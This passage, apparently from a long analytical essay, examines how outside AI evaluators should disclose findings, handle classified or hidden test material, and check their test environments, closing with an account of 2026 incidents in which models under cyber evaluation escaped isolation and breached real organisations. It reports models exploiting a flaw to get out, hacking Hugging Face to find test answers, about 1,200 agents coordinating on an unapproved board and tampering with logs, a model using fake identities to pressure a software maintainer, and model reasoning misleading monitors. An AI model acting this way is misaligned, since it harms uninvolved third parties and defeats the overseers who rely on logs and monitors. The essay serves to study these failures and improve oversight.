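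Under the fourth option, the evaluator may send a largely unredacted report to a government body on day eight if the board lets the launch go ahead. The contract would name that body and specify what the evaluator must still leave out. The body could prevent the harm if it had the power to order a delay, but otherwise it could do little more than ask questions in the two days left.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers adopt the second and third options now, with serious or unresolved concerns going to the board. They want escalation to government to be added later for particularly serious cases in which the board has failed to act, but they expect this to be difficult to arrange while companies accept evaluators voluntarily. They also think contracts should protect individual evaluators who report serious dangers to the authorities, especially when there is no agreed procedure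 or it fails.

This order makes sense because most developers will fix a serious problem once the right person knows about it. But each stage needs a deadline, as in section 10A, or a slow reply will have the same effect as a refusal. The evaluator should also be able to skip a stage when waiting would make the warning useless. If it had found the sabotage on day nine, it would have had to tell the senior employee and the board at the same time.

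Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. Developers would publish a response saying which recommendations they will adopt and when, and why they reject the others. They could remove sensitive information from a report but could not block it. Some contracts, however, might include an exit clause that lets a developer stop publication and disclose only the purpose and dates of the review. The clause may persuade a nervous company to take part, but it could also mislead the public. People who hear that independent experts spent a month inside a company may assume the experts found nothing serious.

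### What the law requires of evaluators

Unlike section 10A, the main AI laws place their reporting duties on the developer and not on the outside reviewer.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes a safe harbour for evaluators. It also requires developers that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. These developers must report serious incidents and include available reports from outside evaluators in their submissions to the EU's AI Office. These provisions may bring an evaluator's finding to a regulator's attention, but the developer submits the reports, and the evaluator has no duty to check that it has done so.

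California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state must also provide a way for the public to report these incidents, which evaluators may use but don't have to. Many of the things evaluators find would not count as incidents. The definition covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, but it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, which would often provide an evaluator's best evidence.

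New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The deadline is much shorter than California's usual one, but the duty to report still falls on the developer. A company that wrongly concludes nothing dangerous happened won't file a report, and the act doesn't require an evaluator who knows better to file one.

Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to the rules for financial auditors. From 2028, it will require large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements, which include publishing a framework. But a company could follow a weak framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model, so an auditor could see a danger and, as under section 10A, have no violation to record.

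These laws don't require evaluators to report dangers to a government, so the exception for legally required disclosures in OpenAI's published terms doesn't apply. A narrow law could change that by requiring an evaluator to tell a named agency about strong evidence of grave danger if the developer had failed to address the danger. Developers might respond by restricting evaluators' access, so the law would also have to require them to provide it.

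### How access and disclosure affect each other

An evaluator with too little access may be unable to tell whether a developer has fixed a problem it reported. The British government's AI Security Institute spent six hours finding a way round the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and reported it to the company. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't run proper tests of the final version, so it couldn't confirm the fix.

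An evaluator that lacks good evidence for a verdict should say so. It can also refuse to give one. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Declining is better than offering reassurance without good evidence, but it is much more useful when the evaluator explains what it would have needed to reach a verdict.

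Developers have legitimate reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator working in the office may overhear a conversation about an unrelated product or learn how the company's engineers solve hard problems. That knowledge would be valuable to a rival, and the company can't make the evaluator forget it. The most sensitive information may also be necessary for judging the risk, since a company's training methods are both trade secrets and a possible cause of bad behaviour in its models.

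Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar problems. Developers can keep evaluators away from unrelated work, make them use company laptops and check what they take out of the building. They can also ask evaluators to wait before joining a competitor, as some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might be less likely to leak secrets than an employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately. Evaluators also often need only a small sample of training data to look for problems, while rivals would mostly want the data in bulk.

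These replies are fairly convincing about trade secrets, but they don't remove the fear of embarrassment or lawsuits. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could likewise order an AI company to hand over an evaluator's written warning. While assessments remain voluntary, the companies that accept the most scrutiny take on a risk that less careful competitors avoid. Charnock and colleagues think that developers will largely have to accept this risk, because an assessment that could never embarrass a developer wouldn't reassure anyone.

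Whether a duty to report outside the company does more good than harm depends on how well the developer responds to private warnings. Suppose an evaluator with full access finds ten serious problems a year and the developer fixes nine. A duty to go to the government can add at most one more fix, so it does harm if it frightens the developer into restricting access and the evaluator then misses two problems. If the developer fixes only five, the duty could be worth having even if the evaluator then misses four. Escalating only unresolved problems makes the developer less likely to restrict access, because a developer that fixes the problems it hears about has little to fear.

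The developer can also use access as a reward. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review. Starting small with a new partner isn't sinister, but the prospect of more access gives SecureBio a reason to worry about how Anthropic will receive its report. A contract could reduce that pressure by stating what an evaluator must do to earn more access, such as meeting security rules and deadlines, and by barring the developer from refusing access because of the evaluator's findings.

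## Evaluators who cannot tell developers everything: nuclear secrets and hidden test questions

Most secrecy terms in evaluators' contracts protect the developer. But an evaluator may also have good reason to keep something from the developer it is trying to warn. Its evidence might be a state secret, or revealing a test's questions might make the test useless. The evaluator can usually still say that the danger exists, but deciding how much more to say is difficult.

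### Testing for knowledge that a company may not have

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the US government treats information about how to design a nuclear weapon as secret from the moment anyone produces it. An official who knowingly passes it to someone without clearance commits a crime. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone build a bomb therefore has to test the model without knowing all the right answers.

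OpenAI had this problem with o1, released in 2024. In the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies it, OpenAI concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon. It added that it had used no classified information, so it couldn't assess certain steps, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy. If o1 could have helped with one of those steps, OpenAI would have made a reasonable mistake, and the government scientists best placed to correct it could not lawfully have explained why it was wrong.

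Anthropic asked such scientists for help. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American nuclear weapons, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its experts tried to get the model to help with harmful tasks such as developing weapons, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same way. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model.

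Anthropic runs no nuclear tests of its own and doesn't publish the agency's results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains that the NNSA gives the company "only high-level metrics and guidance". That is much less than most evaluators would tell a developer, but even a one-word verdict can correct a false belief. In the invented release decision from the first section, the developer put the chance that its model was dangerous at 1 in 11, and waiting became the better choice above 1 in 9. Suppose that a government laboratory says "dangerous" about 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. The word is then 18 times as likely to come up if the model is dangerous:

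Odds after the verdict = 1/10 × 18 = 1.8, or a probability of about 64%.

The developer should now wait, though it has learned nothing about bombs.

### Turning secret knowledge into a filter

An evaluator's verdict can be enough to stop a release, but the developer needs more detail to know what to fix. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The company says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Such a list still reveals which topics worry the agency, but the agency can leave out why those topics matter and the correct answers to dangerous questions.

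Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or benign. Testing it was awkward because the NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated hundreds of artificial conversations from example prompts the NNSA supplied, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels and suggested improvements, and the two sides repeated the process.

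The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, wrongly flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning, because the missed prompts were 5.2% of the concerning ones but only 3.8% of the whole set. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300, so there may have been only about 80 benign prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of benign conversations would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of 80.

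A small error rate matters more in real use, where nearly all conversations are harmless. If 10 in every 10,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were concerning, a classifier with a 3% false-positive rate would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 300 others. When Anthropic tried the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts without knowing it was running.

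Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the project security theatre. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. This is a fair objection to treating the classifier as proof that Claude was dangerous. But people can sometimes work out secrets from public physics. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without access to secrets to design an atomic bomb, and they produced a credible design. A sufficiently capable model might do the same. The NNSA presumably knows how close Claude has come, and partial disclosure can correct the developer's belief, but outsiders can't settle the argument while the results remain secret.

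### Other developers and other dangers

Anthropic offered to share its method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. Getting a model onto a classified network is becoming easier. NNSA (2025) announced in August that its Los Alamos laboratory was running OpenAI's models on a classified supercomputer, though for national security research rather than to test them for hazards.

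The US government has since set up a broader voluntary programme, in which developers may give it access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the National Security Agency has a key role. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that the testing framework is confidential and that neither side has to publish results or say whether a company took part. A developer may therefore receive a useful private warning, but the public has no way of knowing whether it did or how it responded.

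In biology, evaluators have tried asking about something harmless instead. SecureBio wrote questions about the unusual knowledge needed to engineer harmless organisms, as a stand-in for the skills needed to design a new biological weapon. These safer questions are easier to share, but it is harder to judge the hazard from the answers. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported an average score of 45%, while SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 10%. Anthropic treated the result as weak evidence because nobody knew what score would indicate danger.

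A developer that relies on one government agency and does not test its own models for nuclear risks could also lose its only source of warnings for reasons unrelated to the danger. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology after a dispute about military uses of Claude. The dispute had nothing to do with whether Claude could help someone build a bomb. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology.

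### Why evaluators hide their questions

An evaluator with no state secrets may still want to keep its test secret. Volkswagen programmed some of its cars to recognise the official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and how long the engine had been running. The cars controlled their emissions properly during the test and polluted more on the road. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, suggest that Volkswagen could not have done this so precisely without detailed knowledge of the test. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when an evaluator is testing its model and controls the computers that run the model.

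A developer can also spoil a test by accident. If the questions end up in the training data, the model may remember the answers, so a high score no longer shows that it can solve new problems. Anthropic found a version of this with Claude Opus 4, which could score very highly on some tests of pathogen analysis by searching the literature or recalling what it already knew. Leaked questions make a model look more dangerous than it is. Training the model to refuse the particular questions in the test causes the opposite error.

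Even a summary of the scoring method can distort the result. If a developer knows that an evaluator will count only the harmful requests its filter catches, the developer can get an excellent score by blocking nearly everything. The NNSA's check avoided this problem by including benign prompts too.

One partial solution is to write the questions after training the model. In September 2026 OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had constructed after training. Such questions can't have leaked into that model's training, but they can leak into the next model's once they have been used.

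### When both sides have secrets

Bucknall and colleagues call the general difficulty a mutual privacy problem, and define it with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P_E and R_M be the same things the other way round. The problem is mutual when neither overlap is empty:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅.

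Training data is often in the first overlap. The developer wants to protect it, but the evaluator may need it to tell whether a model worked something out or copied it. For example, GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in computer code looks less impressive if its training data contained many such drawings. Test questions can fall into the second overlap. The developer may not care about the questions, but it wants to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits, and watching the evaluator work may reveal the questions.

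In practice, the developer's secrets get more protection than the evaluator's. Questions sent through an API reach the developer's computers, and an evaluator may be unable to verify the developer's promise not to store them. For this reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, kept their most secret questions away from OpenAI's o3. They tested it on a "semi-private" set instead, accepting that those questions might leak.

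Bucknall and colleagues discuss three ways to protect both sides. The simplest is a neutral intermediary that can see everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control, and both sides have to trust the intermediary.

Cryptography might reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and researchers have used such proofs to audit models whose inner workings stay secret. But those designs assume that the developer can see the whole audit. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that could guarantee evaluators that a developer wasn't recording their questions.

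The remaining approach uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip. The developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the questions, and ideally only the score comes out. An early demonstration could run only standard benchmarks, and the developer still had to reveal the model's architecture. The method also doesn't suit a human expert who wants to ask unplanned questions about a strange answer.

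### Reporting the danger and keeping the test

An evaluator can give a useful warning with existing technology. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator has written 200 questions about breaking into the control systems of water plants. It asks a new model 100 of them through the developer's API and keeps the other 100 unused. The model gives workable answers to 45 (95% confidence interval about 36% to 55%), while human specialists average 30. The developer's own tests had suggested that the model was no better than a beginner.

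The evaluator reports the hazard, both scores and one complete question, along with the model's answer and the graders' reasons for thinking the attack would work. The developer now knows what the danger is and roughly how serious it is, and can check one example itself. It postpones the release and works on a fix.

Two weeks later the evaluator asks all 200 questions. If the model gives workable answers to 4 of the old questions and 5 of the new ones, the fix seems to work generally. If it gives workable answers to 4 of the old questions and 41 of the new ones, the fix covers little more than the questions that passed through the developer's computers. Someone may have trained the model on those questions deliberately, or an automatic process may have collected them for training.

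If the evaluator had handed over all 200 questions at the start and the developer had trained the model to refuse them, a later score of 8 out of 200 would have looked like good evidence that the model was safe. The evaluator would have corrected one reasonable mistake and helped to cause another. But keeping questions back makes more work for the evaluator, who must write new ones for the next model because the second round uses up the hidden half.

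### Findings that a developer cannot inspect

The obvious objection is that a developer can't fix or contest a finding without seeing the details. The evaluator may have set up the model wrongly, or marked a useless answer as a dangerous one. With only a score and one sample, the developer may be unable to find the error and could delay a safe product needlessly. Details also make flaws easier to fix because they show the developer where to look. When the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI worked with it to find and fix security flaws.

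A developer may also know things that would improve the test. After METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that this help is valuable, but think evaluators could get much of it if they had more access to the model and more information about it. Evaluators may then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but Bucknall and colleagues think independence is worth the extra time.

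Independent checking answers much of the objection about errors. In the water-plant case, a second evaluator could receive the full test under a promise of secrecy, repeat 20 of the questions and check the grading. A different national laboratory could do the same for questions about nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators whose work is good enough, which would give developers and the public some reason to trust results they can't inspect. Neither arrangement helps much if everyone shares a mistaken idea of what a dangerous answer looks like.

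A developer could also send its own staff to check the evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that OpenAI planned to have researchers with security clearances review how the laboratories used its models and advise them on safety. Staff like these could read the secret transcripts of a hazard test and tell their colleagues whether the finding was sound. They couldn't explain why, so the company would still have to trust them, but they would be its own employees. However, the government decides who gets a clearance, which could be a problem for a company in a dispute with the president. Hidden test questions are easier to handle, because the developer can choose a reviewer who has no part in training models.

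Evaluators can also share their evidence in stages. They should first describe the hazard and its severity and provide a sample of the evidence, because the developer needs these before deciding whether to release the model. If the developer disputes the result, the evaluator can share more of the questions that have already passed through the developer's computers, since these are no longer reliably secret. The evaluator can hand over the rest when it retires the test, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. If the evidence involves nuclear secrets, the evaluator may never be able to hand over the rest.

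A developer needs less proof to act on an uncertain warning when the response is minor, so it can reasonably add a filter or wait two weeks on the word of a competent evaluator. Before abandoning a model that took months to train, it can fairly insist that someone it trusts examine the evidence.

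## The 2026 test breaches at Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute

An evaluator may also be wrong about its own test. Between January and July 2026, AI models that Irregular was testing broke into the systems of companies uninvolved in the tests. For most of that time, neither Irregular nor the models' developers noticed.

### The breach at Hugging Face

The discovery began with a different breach, in one of OpenAI's own tests. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced, in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw that let them out, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to the test.

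Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible, and published an alert. Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that the models were its own, according to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that its security team had also discovered the activity, but didn't say when. The date matters because a company investigating a break-in needs to know who the intruder is. If OpenAI suspected its own models before it was sure, it should have told Hugging Face then.

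METR and Redwood Research later investigated the models' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says that there were about 1,200 agents and that they tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI limited the investigation to 7–13 July, so it can't show what the company knew earlier, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that the company had some warning. If those signs pointed to weak isolation, OpenAI's trust in its test environment was less reasonable than it first appeared.

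### What Anthropic found in its own tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its search on Thursday 23 July. That day it found signs that its model Claude might have reached the internet during tests, and stopped all its hacking evaluations. By 24 July it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

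In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but some of the machines in Irregular's environments were connected to the internet. In six runs, models that were looking for the fictional target got into real systems instead. The worst incident exposed passwords and several hundred rows of a real company's data. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic had managed to reach two affected organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

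Anthropic doesn't explain why it waited from Friday to Monday to tell Irregular. It may have spent the weekend confirming what it had found, but a short message on Friday would have let Irregular disconnect its machines, which other developers' models might have been using. The affected organisations also had reason to want an early warning, because they couldn't change their passwords or report the breach to regulators until they knew about it. The Record points out that British and European law would typically require someone to report a breach of this kind.

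Anthropic published before it had reached the third organisation. That was defensible because other developers needed to know that their tests might have the same fault, and the announcement named none of the three organisations, so it gave attackers little help in finding them.

Anthropic discovered a fourth incident in August. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, the July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found while gathering material for METR's planned investigation of the breaches. The transcripts showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's systems in January. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model first tried eight times to abandon its task, then went on to view one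 person's private information. Irregular had built all four tests. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In the September report, Anthropic also corrected its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that suited their task. When researchers replayed parts of one run with clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

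The July account was incomplete and partly wrong, but Anthropic was still right to publish it. Other developers needed to know promptly about the open connection, while an explanation of why the models had used it could wait. Anthropic had also said that the account reflected its current understanding and might change.

### How the news reached OpenAI, Meta and Google

On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website during a test. The site happened to have the same name as the test's fictional target. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August and added that Irregular had mentioned related incidents at other developers. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face had therefore led, through Anthropic and Irregular, to OpenAI learning eight days later about a separate breach by its own models.

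*Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, says that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters did. If OpenAI had also withheld the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic might not have searched its own tests, and Irregular's machines might have stayed connected for longer.

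Meta confirmed in the first week of August that one of its models had been involved in a breach during Irregular's tests. Google's case became public only on 18 September. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May, and that Google confirmed one of these breaches after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. Google said that it had notified the authorities and made sure the three companies knew, and that Gemini had stopped in all three cases. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had not thought the breaches required public disclosure.

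| Whose models | When the developer learned of the breaches | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July, and August for the fourth | 30 July and 9 September |
| OpenAI | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Late July | First week of August |
| Google | Late July | 18 September |

If Google told the three companies promptly, its public silence did them little harm. A public warning would have been less useful from Google than it was from Anthropic, because by August every developer had reason to check its tests. But the silence left people outside the industry with a misleading picture. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, objects that for months the breaches had looked like separate models breaking out at separate companies, when much of the problem lay with a single supplier. A lawmaker who thinks four developers have each lost control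 of a model may want different rules from one who thinks an evaluator left a connection open.

### Who told whom

Constantin also reports that Irregular told all four developers about the breaches in late July. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, in which Anthropic found the problem and told Irregular. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes an Irregular spokesperson as saying that all relevant labs "were notified in late July", which doesn't specify who notified them. The Business Times attributes the disclosures to Irregular.

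The two accounts are probably both partly true. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular then checked its logs and told the other three developers. It may also have given Anthropic more details about incidents Anthropic had already found. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* supports this order of events, because it says the company took steps to contain the problem after working on it with one of its customers.

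According to Anthropic, a client found the open connection while looking for something else, three months after the earliest incident then known and about six months after the January one. This order of events matters for judging Irregular, because if it had found the connection itself, its monitoring would have worked, though slowly.

Irregular also describes the breaches more narrowly than Anthropic does. It says they came from a single test scenario, in which its engineers had unknowingly chosen the name of a real company. That account fits OpenAI's case, one of Google's and one of Anthropic's, but Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. The shared name explains why several models attacked the same company, but not why machines in the other scenarios were connected to the internet.

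### What Irregular told the public

Irregular first commented on the day of Anthropic's announcement. In Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, a spokesperson praised Anthropic's transparency and said Irregular's investigation was continuing. Irregular had told OpenAI about its breach the day before, but the spokesperson didn't mention any other client in the quoted comments.

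A week later, a journalist asked Irregular whether developers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that a spokesperson declined to give further details because the investigation was still under way. The spokesperson said there were "no current open issues", but wouldn't say whether this referred to faults in the test environment or to undisclosed breaches.

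If Irregular told Google in late July, as it later said, then by 7 August it knew there was a fourth developer. Declining to answer was not a lie, and Irregular had a good reason not to name Google, which was still a client and had its own investigation to run. Even admitting that there was one more client would have nearly identified Google, since only a few companies build models of this kind. These reasons justify a two-week wait better than a seven-week one. Irregular said it had fixed the fault before Anthropic's announcement, so the extra time wasn't needed to protect an exposed system. The wait was longer than the 45 days CERT/CC normally gives a software company to write a patch.

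Irregular's own report is harder to defend. In it, Irregular says it timed publication to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", out of respect for their processes. The report has no date, but it appears to have gone online by mid-August, about a month before Google commented publicly. Anyone who read it then would have concluded that every affected developer had already spoken. Irregular may have meant something narrower by "relevant", but it didn't need to write "all". It could have said that some customers were still completing their reviews, which would have protected Google just as well without misleading anyone.

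### The UK institute's own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in the same week Anthropic was contacting Irregular's victims. The institute had deliberately given models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to see what the models could do without them.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. Within about an hour, the institute had stopped the related tests and isolated the machines. It then reviewed 122 runs and found 19 cases, across 10 runs, where a model had acted against real people or organisations or otherwise gone beyond the test. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 2. In the most serious sequence, a model tried to get harmful code into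 a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases it had been narrowly avoided.

AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after noticing the problem. Before publishing, it told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with GitHub to notify the users whom the model had contacted. AISI also contacted others who were affected, but does not say when. OpenAI says it heard from AISI only on 3 August. AISI gives no date for telling Anthropic, whose model had done most of the damage.

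AISI did better than Irregular in some ways. AISI itself noticed the behaviour within three days of its start, and within a week it had publicly named both developers and listed its own failings. It was also in an easier position, because a government institute doesn't lose income when a developer is unhappy with its report.

Six days was still a long time to leave OpenAI uninformed. AISI had stopped its own tests, but other testers might have been running the same models with open internet connections, and the developers were best placed to warn them. AISI could have told both developers on the first afternoon that their models might have acted against real people and that details would follow. It needed time to read 122 runs before giving those details, and Anthropic's experience shows how easily an early account can go wrong. But it already knew which models it was testing, and a developer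 that checked and found no problem would have lost very little.

In October, AISI and Anthropic published further analyses of the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

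AISI and Anthropic both asked METR for an independent review. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the report covers the company's use of AI in research and is separate from METR's investigation of the breaches. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on the Irregular incidents yet.

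### The duty to check

Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July search. If that is right, Irregular was not keeping anything from its clients before 27 July. The first failure was that nobody had checked. Anthropic's duty to disclose began when it discovered the connection on 23 or 24 July, and Irregular's began when Anthropic told it.

This affects how much blame each side deserves. Anthropic's mistaken belief that the machines were isolated was reasonable only to the extent that the company had good grounds for trusting Irregular's setup. The same belief is harder to excuse in Irregular, which ran the machines and could have tested the connection. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding", which suggests that each side may have assumed something the other had never confirmed.

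An evaluator should have a duty to verify the assumptions its clients rely on when a mistake could hurt outsiders and checking is easy. Both conditions applied here. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access because it believed the environment was sealed, and the companies whose data the models took had no part in the arrangement. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

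Waiting for trouble to show up in the results is much less reliable. Irregular estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Suppose that exactly 1 run in 10,000 goes wrong. A reviewer who reads 1,000 runs chosen at random has less than a 10% chance of seeing an incident:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095.

To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 30,000 runs. This calculation may be too pessimistic, because models probably reached the internet more often than they attacked anyone, and harmless visits would also have revealed the open connection. Anthropic's search found suspicious transcripts on its first day. But someone has to look for them, and Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed evaluation transcripts after the fact, and only a sample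 of them.

A model's reasoning can also mislead automated reviewers. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A test of the connection itself doesn't depend on what the model believes or claims.

One argument against the duty is that a test rests on more assumptions than anyone can verify. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. If every evaluator had to confirm every detail, developers might get fewer safety tests or get them too late. Irregular did check the fictional company's name, but missed the real company's site because it was obscure. A duty to check should therefore require reasonable care, and shouldn't make the evaluator liable for every fault it fails to find. It also makes sense to put the most effort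 into checks that limit the harm from other mistakes, such as checking that the machines are offline, because the clash of names would have harmed nobody if they had been.

Another argument is that the developer should do its own checking. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. That is a sensible attitude for a developer, but an evaluator that relied on it would repeat the original mistake. Two checks are better than one unless each party becomes careless because it trusts the other. If one careful checker misses 10% of faults, two equally careful checkers working independently would together miss only 1%. But if sharing the job makes each of them miss 40%, together they miss 16%, which is worse than one careful checker. Two checkers do better than one careful checker only if each misses less than about 32%. An evaluator and a developer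 can reduce this risk by agreeing on who performs which check and asking for the result in writing.

The duty to check also has limits. AISI would have learned nothing new from a connection test, because its staff had deliberately switched on internet access. Its mistake was in judging how models would use that access. That judgment had been acceptable for earlier models, but the institute admits it didn't revisit it quickly enough. In OpenAI's own test, an ordinary check of the settings would probably have found nothing wrong, since the models escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. These cases call for monitoring that can stop a test while it is running.

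By the end of August Anthropic had made the duty a condition of access. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to keep them offline by default and to verify this before each evaluation. It also asked them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model what it may not touch, and monitor the test as it runs. Outside testing has resumed under these rules, which Anthropic says it also follows internally.

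Once the breaches were public, other evaluators also had reason to check their own tests. METR (2026) announced on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of models hacking outsiders. Before July, an evaluator that had never searched its old tests for break-ins could plausibly say that nobody expected any, but that excuse became much weaker after Anthropic's announcement.

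### The duty to an evaluator's other clients

An evaluator that learns its test environment has a dangerous fault has to decide whether to tell only the client that found the fault or every client that used the environment. Irregular told OpenAI within two days, and apparently told Meta and Google by the end of the month. That is fairly quick, but there is a strong case for telling all of them on the first day.

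Irregular could stop further breaches by disconnecting its machines, without any help from its clients, but undoing the earlier ones would be harder. A developer may have transcripts that show which outside systems its model entered and what the model took, and may be able to identify victims that Irregular has missed. The developer may also be running a similar test elsewhere. Each day that Irregular delays a warning, the developer may delete logs that it doesn't know it should keep, and victims remain unaware that their passwords are exposed.

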